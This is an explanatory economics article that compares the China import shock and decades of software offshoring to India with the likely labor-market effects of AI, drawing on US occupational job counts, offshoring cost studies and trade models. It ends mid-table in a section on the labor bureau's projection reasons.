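When workers in many manufacturing towns in the Midwest and South lost their jobs to Chinese imports, fewer moved away to find work than economists had expected, and other businesses took over fewer of the empty factories. Health, crime and family life got worse too, as the Economic Innovation Group explains in its comparison of the China shock with AI.

Estimates of the total number of jobs lost range from 1 to 2 million, which is small beside the roughly 30 million US jobs that disappear in any year. The average effect on pay was also small. Liu and Trefler cite a 2013 study by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, which found no effect of Chinese imports on the earnings of manufacturing workers and a fall of only 0.8 percent for other workers. But average pay leaves out people who no longer have a job, and according to Liu and Trefler,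 earlier work by the same economists found large effects on unemployment, the number of people in the workforce and disability payments.

The losses did so much damage because they were concentrated in a few industries. About 82 percent of American workers were in industries where Chinese imports did not rise as a share of output between 1991 and 2007. The share rose by 70 percentage points in toys and sporting goods and by 77 in footwear. The Economic Innovation Group counts about 6 million workers in the industries with the largest increases, roughly a third of all manufacturing workers.

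Those industries were also clustered geographically. The group measured exposure across commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, and found that the ten most exposed zones averaged 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone. When a town's main factory closes, its former workers spend less at local shops and restaurants, which then lay off staff too. A central bank can't do much about this because it sets one interest rate for the whole country.

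Most of the highly exposed workers had no more than a high school diploma. The lowest-paid third of workers in exposed industries lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' earnings over the next 16 years, compared with similar workers elsewhere. Middle earners lost much less, and the best-paid third lost almost nothing. Better-paid workers tended to leave exposed firms early, while the others were more likely to stay until a mass layoff, when many of their neighbors were also looking for work.

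Service workers may also have had less to lose when they changed employers. Liu and Trefler cite research suggesting that high pay in manufacturing often came with a particular job, for instance because a union had negotiated it. A steelworker who moves to a warehouse loses the union wage. In services, high pay depended more on the worker's own skills, which a displaced analyst can take to another employer.

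### Would an AI shock be milder?

The Economic Innovation Group argues that the people and places most exposed to AI resemble those that fared well during the China shock. The table uses the group's broadest definition of AI exposure, which counts workers as exposed if AI could do at least half of their tasks.

| | China shock | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers highly exposed | About 5% | 27% |
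| Exposed workers with an advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Exposed workers with a high school diploma or less | More than half | 17% |
| Exposed workers in the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure in the ten most exposed areas | 5.8 times the average | 1.2 times the average |

Some of the difference in education arises because Americans now stay in school longer. But the gap remains when each exposed group is compared with the average worker of its time. Workers exposed to Chinese imports were 10 percentage points more likely than the average worker of the early 1990s to have no more than a high school diploma. The groups exposed to AI are 14 to 24 points less likely than today's average worker to have no more than a high school diploma.

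The group believes educated, well-paid workers recover more easily from job loss because they are more willing to move and their skills are useful to more employers. The same pattern appeared in the recession of 2007 to 2009 and in the decline of coal mining. Areas with many graduates also tend to have growing populations and more people starting businesses. If AI caused heavy job losses across the country, lower interest rates would help more than they could when the losses were in a single factory town.

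Liu and Trefler's results partly support this argument. In their 2017 draft, each extra year of schooling reduced a worker's chance of switching down by a little over 1 percentage point. But rising imports still increased the number of workers who switched down, even though about half of the sample had college degrees.

Evidence from past shocks may also overstate how easily educated workers would recover from AI automation. A well-paid manager who left a shoe company in 1999 could look for work in industries that Chinese imports did not affect. An accountant displaced by AI might find that jobs in finance, marketing and administration were shrinking too. Transferable skills would protect the accountant less if employers in all those fields were buying the same technology.

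The ratio of 1.2 shows that exposure to AI is spread evenly across areas, but the level can still be high. If the ratios hold for shares of workers, and 27 percent of workers in the average area are exposed to AI, then about 32 percent are exposed in the ten most exposed areas. For Chinese imports, an average of 5 percent and a ratio of 5.8 give 29 percent in the hardest-hit areas. A typical area today would therefore have nearly as large a share of workers exposed to AI as the hardest-hit areas had exposed to Chinese imports. The outcome then depends on how many exposed workers lose their jobs.

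The group considers two ways its forecast could be wrong. AI could spread much faster than Chinese imports did, since an employer might be able to replace someone who works on a laptop by installing an AI agent. It could also displace a much larger share of workers. The China shock eliminated 1 to 2 million jobs, and the share of workers exposed to AI on the broadest measure is 5.7 times as large. If exposed workers lost their jobs at the same rate, an economy the size of that period's would lose about 6 to 11 million jobs. Spread over 16 years, those losses would add at most 0.7 million a year to the 30 million jobs that disappear each year anyway. Over two years, they would add 3 to 6 million a year, many in the same kinds of office work.

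The Economic Innovation Group thinks such a fast and large shock is unlikely, mainly because replacing millions of workers would require a vast amount of computing hardware. Data centers take time to build and already face political opposition, and prices for information processing equipment have been rising at the fastest rate since 1959. These constraints are a good reason to expect delay, but they will matter less if AI systems come to need less computing power per task. The group also expects an AI shock large enough to destroy many jobs to bring rapid economic growth, which would create demand for other workers. That growth would help most if the new jobs suited the people who lost the old ones, but in both Crinò's and Wright's studies the gains and losses fell largely on different groups.

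The China shock and service offshoring offer little guidance on people who have not yet started their careers. The Economic Innovation Group notes that workers with short tenure and weak ties to the labor force fared worst after Chinese imports rose. New graduates have the education that protected older workers but lack their experience, and some of the early evidence on AI concerns them. Liu and Trefler's method would miss harm to people employers never hired, because it starts with workers who already have an occupation.

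## How does software offshoring save money, and what limits the saving?

Software offshoring saves money when the wage gap is bigger than the coordination cost. In 2003 Indian suppliers charged about a fifth of the American hourly rate, but one of the most experienced American buyers was saving only a little over 20 percent. Clients had to write detailed specifications, teach suppliers their business, check the results, and start again when trained people left. These costs were low for some kinds of work and high for others, which helps explain why some work moved offshore early and some hardly moved.

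### From exported programmers to offices in Bangalore

The trade began with programmers who traveled to the client. Dossani and Kenney's *Implications of Globalization for Software Engineering* dates its start to 1974, when Burroughs, an American maker of mainframe computers, asked its Indian sales agent, Tata Consultancy Services, for programmers to install software for a client in the United States. Tata is now one of India's largest software firms. Moving the work to India was hardly possible then. A 1973 law limited foreign companies to a 40 percent stake in an Indian business, IBM and others closed their Indian operations, and import duties more than doubled the price of a computer. As late as 1988, only 10 percent of the Indian software industry's workers were in India.

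Two changes in the 1980s let more Indian programmers work from India. First, the computer industry adopted the Unix operating system and the C programming language as common standards, so a programmer could write code on one make of computer for a client who owned another. Somebody else could design the system, and the programmer needed only the specification. Second, India cut its import duties in 1984, allowed foreign firms to open wholly owned export offices, and planned a chain of software parks, the first in Bangalore. Tata Consultancy Services pioneered an arrangement in which foreign partners dealt with the client and designed the software, and programmers in India wrote the code.

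In the late 1990s, companies had to repair older programs that stored years as two digits and might fail in 2000. The work was tedious but easy to describe, and Indian firms took on a lot of it. Data connections were still expensive. In 1998, the American lender Textron Financial spent six months and $100,000 on a data line to the Indian firm Infosys for its year-2000 repairs, plus $10,000 a month to run it (Overby 2003, *The Hidden Costs of Offshore Outsourcing*, CIO magazine). The internet then made data transmission much cheaper. By the Indian industry's count, India's software exports grew from $105 million in 1990 to $5.3 billion in 2000 and $12.2 billion in 2004, although American statistics on the trade differ.

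Multinational companies increasingly opened their own offices in India instead of hiring Indian suppliers. Foreign firms earned 14.5 percent of Indian software revenue in 2001 and 31 percent by 2004. SAP, a German software company, opened an office in Bangalore in 2000 and had 3,200 people there by 2006. Dossani and Kenney estimate that Indian workers made up 3 percent of the programmers working on American software in 1995 and more than 30 percent in 2005.

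### Which tasks move abroad

The standard economic model of this choice comes from Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*. They treat production as a range of tasks, some easier to do from a distance than others. A firm moves task *i* abroad when

*w*\* × β*t*(*i*) < *w*,

where *w* is the home wage and *w*\* the foreign wage. The term β*t*(*i*) is an overhead factor, the number of foreign hours it takes to replace one hour at home. It is at least 1. The *t*(*i*) part differs from task to task, while β reflects the general state of communications, so better videoconferencing lowers the factor for every task at once.

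Suppose a programmer costs $60 an hour at home and $15 abroad. The firm should move a task abroad if its overhead factor is below 60 ÷ 15 = 4. The table applies this rule to an imaginary project with five tasks that would each take 200 hours at home. The overhead factors are illustrative.

| Task | Overhead factor | Cost at home | Cost abroad | Cheaper place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting old code to a new system | 1.5 | $12,000 | $4,500 | Abroad |
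| Testing against a written checklist | 2 | $12,000 | $6,000 | Abroad |
| Coding to a written specification | 3 | $12,000 | $9,000 | Abroad |
| Designing the system | 4.5 | $12,000 | $13,500 | Home |
| Finding out what the client needs | 5 | $12,000 | $15,000 | Home |

The firm moves three of the five tasks offshore, which cuts the project's cost from $60,000 to $43,500. This saves only 27.5 percent, even though foreign labor is 75 percent cheaper by the hour. If the firm moved all five tasks, the project would cost $48,000, and the firm would lose more than a quarter of the saving.

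The model counts all overhead as extra foreign hours, but in practice the client's own staff do much of the specifying and checking, and their time costs more. In this example, 12 minutes of a home programmer's time costs $12, as much as 48 minutes of a foreign programmer's. If every hour of work sent abroad needs that much supervision, the overhead factor rises by 0.8, and coding to a specification would barely be worth offshoring. The same comparison works for AI if the price of running an AI model replaces the foreign wage.

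### Who gains from the saving

Offshoring could raise demand for home programmers, even though they now spend 400 hours on the project instead of 1,000. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg explain this by looking at what happens when offshoring gets cheaper.

If better communications cut every overhead factor by 15 percent, the factor for design would fall from 4.5 to about 3.8. Design would then move abroad too, and the project would cost $3,450 less. Moving design accounts for only $525 of that. The other $2,925 comes from work that was already abroad, so it displaces nobody at home.

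Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call the resulting benefit to workers the productivity effect. The firms that use the most of this kind of labor save the most, so they expand and compete to hire home workers for the remaining tasks. This pushes up wages much as if the workers had become more productive. In the simplest version of the model, a small country has two industries and takes its prices from world markets. A 1 percent fall in β then raises the home wage by a percentage equal to the wage bill abroad divided by the wage bill at home. In the example, before design moves, that is $19,500 ÷ $24,000, or about 0.8 percent.

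This formula shows why the first workers to face offshoring have the most to fear. When hardly any work is abroad, the ratio is close to zero, so cheaper offshoring brings them almost no gain. Two other effects can push wages down. Displaced workers compete for other jobs with the people who already do them, and in a large country the expansion can also lower the price of the products that use their labor. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg find that the productivity effect can outweigh the competition from displaced workers, but only after a lot of work has moved abroad.

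The benefit may not reach the people who lost the work. The firm in the example would need two and a half times as many projects to keep its home programmers working as many hours as before, and a price cut of 27.5 percent would rarely bring in that many. Most of the programmers would have to find work elsewhere, and the model assumes that they do. Kohler and Wrona (2010), in *Offshoring Tasks, yet Creating Jobs?*, added unemployment to the model and found that lower costs could create more or fewer jobs than were sent abroad. Wright, using the same framework to study factories, found that extra output made up for only part of the lost production work.

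### How an 80 percent gap became a 20 percent saving

Overby investigated why companies saved so little when vendors offered to do work for $20 an hour that cost $100 an hour in the United States. United Technologies, which Overby described as a leader in offshoring, was saving just over 20 percent. Overby used interviews with technology executives and consultants to estimate the extra costs as a percentage of the contract's value.

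| Extra cost | Percent of contract |
|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier, including first visits | 1–10 |
| Handing over the work | 2–3 |
| Layoffs, including severance and retention pay | 3–5 |
| Lower productivity, staff turnover and misunderstandings | 3–27 |
| Improving the client's own development process | 1–10 |
| Managing the contract | 6–10 |
| Total | 16–65 |

These costs are too small to explain the whole shortfall. Even at the top of the range, they raise a $20 rate only to $33, which would still save two thirds.

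Much of the rest probably depends on where the foreign staff worked. Clients paid American rates for those who came to the United States, and a packaging manufacturer told Overby that they made up as much as half the team on some projects. With half the team at $100 an hour and half at $20, the average rate is $60, and extra costs of 65 percent bring it to $99. With only a fifth of the team in the United States, the average is $36, or $42 to $59 after the extra costs. Hank Zupnick, the chief information officer of GE Real Estate, said that offshoring did not make financial sense unless 80 to 85 percent of the team was offshore.

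The $100 figure may also have overstated the original cost of the work. Dossani and Kenney put the American wage for writing applications at $25 an hour, although a company also pays for benefits, offices and equipment.

The saving also took time. During the handover, which lasted three months to a year, companies paid both the foreign worker and the employee training that person, and neither produced much. Zupnick knew of executives who gave up after nine months because they had saved nothing. Earlier studies cited in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) suggest that successful projects saved 20 to 50 percent, but about half of all projects saved nothing or cost more than before.

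### Explaining the client's business

Dibbern and colleagues studied six software projects that a large German financial company had sent to Indian suppliers, to find out why the results varied so much. They interviewed managers, team members and suppliers' staff. They looked for what the company spent on top of the supplier's bill to write specifications and designs, pass on knowledge, and coordinate and check the work. These costs were highest where the supplier had to learn things that only the company knew.

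| Work sent to India | Need for company-specific knowledge (1 = greatest) | Company's extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | 1 | High |
| Building a billing system for corporate customers | 2 | High |
| Maintaining a payment platform | 3 | Medium to high |
| Maintaining a customized payment package | 4 | Medium to high |
| Maintaining electronic payment access for companies | 5 | Low |
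| Building a web portal for market information | 6 | Low to medium |

The current-account system was more than 25 years old and contained business rules that the company's staff had forgotten. The supplier was supposed to do 60 percent of the work, but one manager said the company ended up doing 70 percent itself. The web portal, by contrast, needed mainly technical skill, because a developer could display interest rates without knowing how the company calculated them.

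Most of the extra costs arose because suppliers did not know the company's business, not because they cut corners or exploited the contract. Five of the six contracts had a fixed price, which protected the company from a larger bill but did not limit the hours its own staff spent. Suppliers that had worked for the company before required less effort from it, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of the most specialized projects.

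The study covers one company, and its cost levels are the researchers' judgments from 27 interviews, because managers had not recorded the hours they spent. A company that doesn't record those hours can easily believe it is saving money when it is not.

Craig Hergenroether, the technology chief at the packaging manufacturer, told Overby that his staff spent 100 hours writing specifications for a 1,000-hour project. His company had at first saved money by sending specifications to India without bringing the developers over, which led to "silly mistakes". Zupnick believed that an American programmer would tell a client when a request made no sense, while an Indian supplier's programmers might build it as written. The consultancy Meta Group estimated that companies developed applications 20 percent less efficiently in the first two years of an offshore contract.

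### Delay between sites

Herbsleb and Mockus, in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, used records of every requested software change at Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, to measure how long changes took. In one department, with staff in Germany, Britain and India, a change took about 5 days if everyone involved worked at the same site and 12.7 days if they did not. In another, split between the American Midwest and Ireland, a change took 7 days at a single site and 18 days across sites.

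Time zones can't be the main reason, because the ratio was about 2.5 in both departments, and most of the staff in the first were in Germany and Britain, an hour apart. Herbsleb and Mockus found that changes made across sites involved more people, and that changes with more people took longer. In a survey of the first department, staff reported being delayed about twice a month waiting for information from colleagues, whether those colleagues were nearby or at another site. The local delays averaged 0.9 days and the distant ones 2.4.

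When software work is split between sites, much of what is lost is casual conversation. Herbsleb and Grinter studied a project in which the hardest part was combining code from different sites, largely because people no longer picked up news informally. Communication can drop off over short distances too. Herbsleb and Mockus cite research in which engineers whose offices were 30 meters apart communicated almost as rarely as engineers many miles apart.

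Distance did less harm to quality at Microsoft. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, compared the program files in the Windows Vista operating system. Files written by teams in different places had about 10 percent more failures in the six months after release than files written by teams in one place, and the difference almost disappeared after adjusting for team size. They also point out that location no longer had a significant effect in the Lucent data once Herbsleb and Mockus accounted for the number of people and the size of the change. But if distance is the reason more people become involved, adjusting for their number hides part of the effect of distance.

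Microsoft's own employees wrote all of Vista, using the same tools and processes at every site. This suggests that distance alone need not harm quality, and that companies that hire outside suppliers must also deal with different habits and unfamiliar systems.

Time zone differences sometimes sped up the work. The retailer RadioShack could send out work at 4 p.m. and have it back by 10 the next morning, but it then needed extra testers to keep up.

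### Staff turnover, rising pay and control

When trained programmers leave, the client pays to train their replacements. Indian suppliers lost as many as 35 percent of their staff in a year, according to an industry association that Overby cites. SAP's own Bangalore office lost more than 30 percent of its staff each year while managers in Germany gave them odd pieces of work. SAP then gave the office all the programming on selected projects, and later some of the management as well. By the end of 2006 the rate had fallen to 12 percent. The cost of turnover, which at first limited offshoring, thus led SAP to send more responsible work abroad.

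Rising pay abroad narrows the wage gap. In the worked example, coding to a specification is worth moving only while foreign programmers cost less than $20 an hour, and at $30 the firm would move only the conversion of old code. Dossani and Kenney do not report Indian wages over time, but revenue per employee at Indian software exporters roughly doubled in the 1990s, from about $16,000 to $33,000, then rose only to about $35,000 by 2004. Part of the rise may reflect more sophisticated work. The gap was still large in 2006, when the chip company Broadcom put its costs in India at a third of its American costs.

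Some companies were also reluctant to let an outside firm handle valuable code. Agilent, which makes measurement equipment, kept most of its Indian work in-house when it started there in 2001 because it worried about its intellectual property and losing control. It kept American and Indian staff on the same work for six months in case the move failed.

Ketera, Netscaler and Tensilica, three young technology companies in California, hired Indian suppliers and later replaced them with their own subsidiaries. The engineers at Ketera's supplier were unproductive and kept leaving, though Ketera had only one software architect for about 80 engineers, less than half the usual ratio. Tensilica found that good engineers did not want to work for a contractor. Companies also had to pay people to manage suppliers. GE Real Estate assigned somebody to this half-time, at a salary of $50,000.

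### What moved first and what stayed

After three decades, software offshoring was still selective. Dossani and Kenney put India's share of world spending on software services in 2003 at 16 percent for one kind of work and less than 2 percent for everything else.

| Type of work | World spending, 2003 | India's share | US wage per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing applications | $18 billion | 16.4% | $25 |
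| Running clients' systems for them | $125 billion | 1.6% | $60–120 |
| Consulting and system design | $42 billion | Under 1% | $80–120 |
| Fitting software packages together | $62 billion | Under 1% | $40 |
| Installing and supporting hardware and software | $92 billion | Under 1% | $18–25 |
| Training | $19 billion | 0% | $40 |

Which work moved offshore depended on how much contact with the client it needed, as well as on the wage gap. Consulting costs the most per hour in the United States, but it stayed there because consultants have to find out what the client needs. Installing equipment takes less skill than programming, but it stayed too because someone usually had to visit the client. Programming, which falls between the two in skill, moved because it needed the least client contact.

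Offshore offices took on harder work as they gained experience. Programming fell from 90 percent of India's software exports in 1995 to 60 percent in 2005, while research, engineering and product development rose from 8 percent in 1999 to 23 percent in 2005. Agilent's Indian office began with parts lists and data entry in 2001 and was working on chip-design software three years later. A project to automate tests failed at first because the American and Indian teams coordinated badly, and improved when the company allowed more time for it. In the model's terms, experience lowered the overhead factor, so companies could save money by moving tasks that had previously been too expensive to move.

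Contact with customers was harder to move offshore. Broadcom's engineers in Bangalore designed chips and filed for 140 American patents between 2003 and 2005, but a team in California handled marketing. Customers' requirements often changed after a chip's release and were hard to follow from India, so when the Bangalore team led a project, it sent an engineer to the United States for eight weeks. Dossani and Kenney found no successful product that had originated in India by 2006, although Indian engineers did much of the work on products conceived elsewhere. All seven companies in their case studies kept their Indian operations, so the studies provide little evidence about companies that closed theirs.

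### Why pay gaps persist online

Remote work should make it easier to hire where wages are lower, and if clients treated workers everywhere as interchangeable, competition would eventually close the gap in pay. Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues tested this in *The International Price of Remote Work* (2021), using data from a large website where clients hire freelancers for jobs that need only a computer or phone. They collected the hourly rates, ratings, test scores and work histories of about 100,000 freelancers in 183 countries.

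A freelancer's location accounted for more than a third of the variation in pay, over twice as much as all the other recorded characteristics of workers, clients and jobs combined. Indian freelancers charged about a third of what Americans did. Freelancers in a country with twice the income per person earned about 16 percent more on average, and the pattern was very similar among American states. Differences in experience, occupation and clients' locations did not explain this pattern.

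Brinatti and colleagues conclude that freelancers' pay depends partly on what they could earn locally, so a programmer in Hyderabad can accept a rate that one in Seattle would refuse. Some of the pay gap between countries may also reflect qualities that clients notice but that are missing from the data, such as fluency in English or familiarity with American business. However, average pay varied only a quarter as much between countries as income per person did.

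Foreign competition affected freelancers' pay. When foreign competitors cut their rates by 10 percent, freelancers' own rates fell by about 5 percent. Indian freelancers had about a fifth of the market, so a 10 percent cut in their rates alone would lower American rates by about 1 percent. Pay also differed less between countries in the occupations where American clients hired abroad most often.

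The same data show that a job can be fully remote without being easy to offshore. American clients gave only a third of grant-writing contracts to people abroad, but nearly all interior design contracts. In legal work, 96 percent of international law contracts went abroad, compared with 6 percent of tax law contracts. All of these jobs could be done remotely, so the cost of sending files can't explain the difference. A tax lawyer has to know the client's tax system, just as the suppliers in Dibbern's study had to know how the German company's accounts worked.

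## What happened to software jobs in the United States?

The number of computer programmers in the United States has fallen by more than two thirds since the mid-2000s, while the number of software developers has roughly doubled. Offshoring moved more coding than design work abroad, so it probably explains part of this difference. But employers also handed coding work to developers, and better tools let each person write more code. Nobody appears to have measured how much each contributed.

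### Two neighboring occupations

In the government's classification, a programmer turns somebody else's design into working code. A software developer finds out what users need, designs the program, and may also write the code. The BLS called developers "software engineers" until about 2010. Blinder had scored programmers at 100 for offshorability and software engineers at 74.

The most useful series comes from the job counts that the BLS uses as the baseline for its ten-year projections. These counts include self-employed people and appear in the BLS's careers guide, the Occupational Outlook Handbook.

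| Year | Programmers | Average change per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 435,000 | |
| 2008 | 426,700 | −1% |
| 2010 | 363,100 | −8% |
| 2016 | 294,900 | −3% |
| 2019 | 213,900 | −10% |
| 2024 | 121,200 | −11% |

The first three figures are from the 2008–09 chapter *Computer Programmers*, the 2010–11 chapter *Computer Software Engineers and Computer Programmers* and the 2012–13 chapter *Computer Programmers*. CodeGuru's *Occupational Outlook for Programmers and Developers* reports the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count for 2019, and the 2024 count is from the bureau's own *Computer Programmers*.

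The United States lost 305,500 programmer jobs between 2008 and 2024, a fall of 72 percent. About 70 percent of that loss had happened by 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, so language models can't have caused most of it. The decline also began well before 2006. Dossani and Kenney put the number of programmers at 570,000 in 1995 and about 450,000 in 2005.

Software engineers held 909,600 jobs in 2008. By 2024 there were 1,693,800 developers, an increase of 86 percent, according to O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. Developer and programmer jobs combined grew by 36 percent, from about 1.34 million to 1.82 million, but programmers' share of the total fell from 32 to 7 percent.

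### Which count to use

The 69 percent fall from Blinder's 389,000 programmers to the 121,200 of 2024 probably mixes figures from two sources. Blinder's figure is close to the 396,020 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2006*, the BLS survey of employers, and well below the 435,000 in the projections series for the same year. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026) explains that the employer survey covers only wage and salary jobs, while the projections also include the self-employed and a wider set of workers.

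The employer survey counted 109,870 programmers in 2024, according to *Computer Programmers*, a page in a trade college directory. That is also 72 percent below the 2006 figure, so the two series show the same percentage fall.

The government's household survey found 381,000 programmers in 2025, according to an unofficial site, AI Work Index. That is about three times as many as in the employer-based counts. People describe their own work in a household survey, and many whose employers list them as developers may call themselves programmers.

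Changes in the classification also make the counts harder to compare over time. The BLS revised its list of occupations in 2010 and again in 2018, and programmers have had three different codes since 2008. Under the 2006 definition, programmers might also program websites, but by 2010 the BLS had a separate occupation for web developers, so some people may have left the programmer count that year without changing jobs. The number of programmers fell by 63,600 between 2008 and 2010, while the number of software engineers barely changed. The recession and the new codes may both have contributed.

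Software developer jobs grew 89 percent between 2008 and 2025, from 909,600 (then counted as software engineers) to 1,717,800. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives a larger total of 1,905,400 jobs for 2025, but that includes 187,600 software testing jobs. Comparing that total with the 2008 figure would overstate growth at 109 percent.

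### Did programmers become developers?

An employer could have given a programmer the title of developer, and perhaps more design work, or let the programmer go and had developers write the code. Job counts don't distinguish between these cases, although the programmer loses a job only in the second.

The BLS has described this kind of shift for years. In the 2010–11 edition of the Handbook, it reported that programmers were starting to help with design and finding out what users needed. In the latest edition, it notes that some developers write code themselves instead of giving instructions to programmers.

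The BLS's old forecasts offer some indirect evidence that employers moved work from programmers to software engineers. In 2008 the BLS projected that the two occupations together would grow by 21 percent in ten years, or about 1.9 percent a year, and they did grow at about that rate over the 16 years to 2024. But it expected programmers to lose only 3 percent of their jobs in a decade, and it expected software engineers to grow by about 2.8 percent a year when the actual rate was 4 percent. A shift of work between the occupations would explain why the forecast was right about the total but not the split, though two unrelated errors could also have canceled out.

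The shift in job titles from programmer to developer could account for the whole decline in programmer jobs, because developers gained 784,200 jobs while programmers lost 305,500. Household survey data suggest the shift could at least be large. The survey counted about 260,000 more programmers in 2025 than the projections count for 2024, a gap equal to 85 percent of the programmer jobs lost since 2008. But the household count was probably higher than the others in 2008 too, so later changes in job titles probably don't explain the whole gap.

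### How much could offshoring and better tools explain?

Estimates of the effect of offshoring vary widely. Crinò estimated that it caused about a tenth of programmers' job losses between 1997 and 2002. Dossani and Kenney's figures suggest the effect could have been much larger. If Indian workers went from 3 to 30 percent of the programmers working on American software between 1995 and 2005, their number rose from about 18,000 to about 193,000, a gain of 175,000, while the United States lost 120,000 programming jobs.

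The two results can both be right. The Indian total is an upper limit on what offshoring displaced, because clients would not have bought some of that work at a higher price.

Better tools are an older explanation than AI. In the 2008–09 edition, the BLS mentioned tools that combine writing, testing and debugging code, and libraries of ready-made code that save programmers from rewriting routine parts. It also pointed to packaged software and to users who wrote their own programs. Dossani and Kenney likewise reported that much routine programming had been automated by 2005.

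Better tools could explain the entire decline since 2008 only if each programmer's output had risen by about 8 percent a year for 16 years and employers had not wanted more programming. If output had risen by a more ordinary 2 percent a year, the same amount of work would have needed 27 percent fewer programmers.

The table puts the explanations on the same scale. For 2008 to 2024, it applies Crinò's share and the ACM task force's forecast that 2 to 3 percent of IT jobs would move abroad each year.

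| Explanation | Programming jobs lost | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Offshoring, at Crinò's share | 31,000 | 10% |
| Offshoring, at 2–3 percent of jobs a year | 118,000–165,000 | 39–54% |
| Better tools, at 2 percent a year | 116,000 | 38% |
| Work or titles passing to developers | 0–305,500 | 0–100% |

These are rough calculations, and the rows overlap. When a company replaces a team of programmers with a package from a vendor whose code comes from Bangalore, both tools and offshoring are responsible. A company might also send routine coding to India and give the rest to its developers. Separating the causes would take records of what individual companies sent abroad, which tools they bought and how their job titles changed. Dossani and Kenney complained in 2006 that even the basic trade data were inadequate.

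### Cheaper software and more of it

While these changes reduced the need for programmers, demand for software grew. If programmers had kept their 2008 share of jobs in the two occupations, there would have been about 580,000 programmers in 2024, about 458,000 more than there were. The explanations in the table therefore have to account for a gap about 50% larger than the fall in the number of programmers.

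Part of that demand came from lower prices, because customers buy more software when it costs less. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose that better tools or cheaper foreign labor multiply the software a company gets from each American worker by *g*, and that the company passes the whole saving on to its customers. If the elasticity is ε, American employment changes by a factor of

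*g*^(ε − 1).

If output per worker doubles, employment rises by 41 percent when the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent when it is 0.5. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the extra sales offset the saving in labor and employment stays the same.

The 36 percent growth in the two occupations doesn't establish that the elasticity for software is above 1, because demand also grew for reasons that had little to do with price. The BLS attributed the growth it expected after 2008 to the internet, mobile devices, health care systems and spending on security. The arrival of smartphones, for example, created demand for software to run on them. Calculating the elasticity from job counts would also require an estimate of how much software people would have bought at the old price.

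The effect of cheaper programmers on software sales probably also differs by type of software. Dossani and Kenney note that buyers of systems software, such as the operating system for a company's servers, will pay a high price for quality and compatibility. Cheaper programmers would increase sales of systems software less than sales of applications, such as accounting programs. An estimate for one type may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

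Demand for software workers was stronger than demand for workers in general. Employment in the two software occupations grew by 42 percent between 2010 and 2024, while total US employment grew by about 19 percent between 2010 and 2025. Programming jobs declined while the software field as a whole grew, so former programmers had related jobs they could move into.

### A more skilled workforce

Dossani and Kenney describe a similar change in the combined workforce that produced American software. The number of programmers grew only from just under 600,000 in 1995 to 650,000 in 2005, and their share of software jobs fell from 38 to 21 percent. These totals match the sum of the American and Indian figures, so even with India included, most of the growth was in work other than programming.

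To judge what software offshoring meant for American jobs, Dossani and Kenney used a study of manufacturers. It found that offshoring low-value work replaced American jobs, while offshoring high-value work was associated with more of them. Programming was the low-value end of software, so the same pattern would imply job losses. Dossani and Kenney acknowledged that nobody knew whether the finding applied to software.

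Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt (2012) came closer to an answer in *Now IT's "Personal"* by combining data on which American companies offshored IT work with data on their employees' occupations. Companies that offshored tended to have a smaller share of their American IT workers in jobs that could be done remotely, and a larger share in jobs that involve working with people. This fits the decline in programmers and the growth in developers, but the study compares companies at a broad level and does not show what happened to the workers who left.

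Companies can also bring foreign programmers to the United States, many of them on temporary H-1B visas. *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.* (John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales, 2017) uses a model of the American economy from 1994 to 2001 to calculate what would have happened without these immigrants. American computer scientists would have earned 2.6 to 5.1 percent more in 2001, and 6.1 to 10.8 percent more Americans would have worked in the field. But immigration also raised the IT sector's output by 1.9 to 2.5 percent and lowered its prices.

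The job counts cover everybody who works in the United States, including immigrants, so the gain of 784,200 developers does not show that the programmers who lost their jobs, or Americans generally, filled the new ones. The study's estimates depend on its model's assumptions about how much immigrants add to innovation, and they cover a boom period.

Between 2010 and 2025, median pay rose 41 percent for programmers, from $71,380 to $100,390, and 50 percent for developers, from $90,530 to $135,980. The median for all workers rose 51 percent. Programmers' slower pay growth is consistent with weak demand for them, but it could also reflect who left the occupation. If employers retitled their best-paid programmers as developers, the median for the remaining programmers would fall even if nobody's pay did.

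### Entry-level work

Programming used to be a way into software for people without much experience. In the 2008–09 edition of the Handbook, the BLS explained that junior programmers worked alone on simple assignments or on a team under close supervision. With experience, they could become software engineers. A two-year degree was enough for some programming jobs, and in 2006 nearly a third of programmers did not have a bachelor's degree. Software engineering jobs commonly required one.

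Simple assignments were the easiest to specify and send abroad, so Yourdon worried about where new graduates would start. The job counts are consistent with that worry but can't confirm it, because they don't separate beginners from people with 20 years' experience. Developer jobs could double while companies hired fewer graduates for each experienced developer.

Projected openings give a rough sense of how much this route into software work has narrowed. For 2024 to 2034, the BLS expects about 5,500 openings a year for programmers, all to replace people leaving the occupation. Its latest projections, which WageDex reproduces, show 4,400 a year for programmers and 95,300 for developers. Many of these openings will go to experienced people, so the figures don't count only entry-level jobs.

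In 2025, 8 percent of the people the household survey counted as programmers were under 25, and 19 percent were 55 or older. The share of young workers would be low in any year, because many people in this field don't finish a degree until they are about 22. To show whether companies had cut back on beginners, a study would have to compare that share with earlier years and allow for the aging of the workforce.

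### From programmers abroad to automation

The BLS gives a reason for each occupation it expects to shrink. In *Factors changing occupational utilization, 2002–12*, it expected programming jobs to decline because companies were shifting their emphasis from programming to design and outsourcing programming to other countries. Its reasons changed in later editions.

| Projection period | Main reasons the BLS gave | Projected change | Actual change |
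|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–16 | Better tools, packaged software, users' own programs, offshoring | −4% | −32% |
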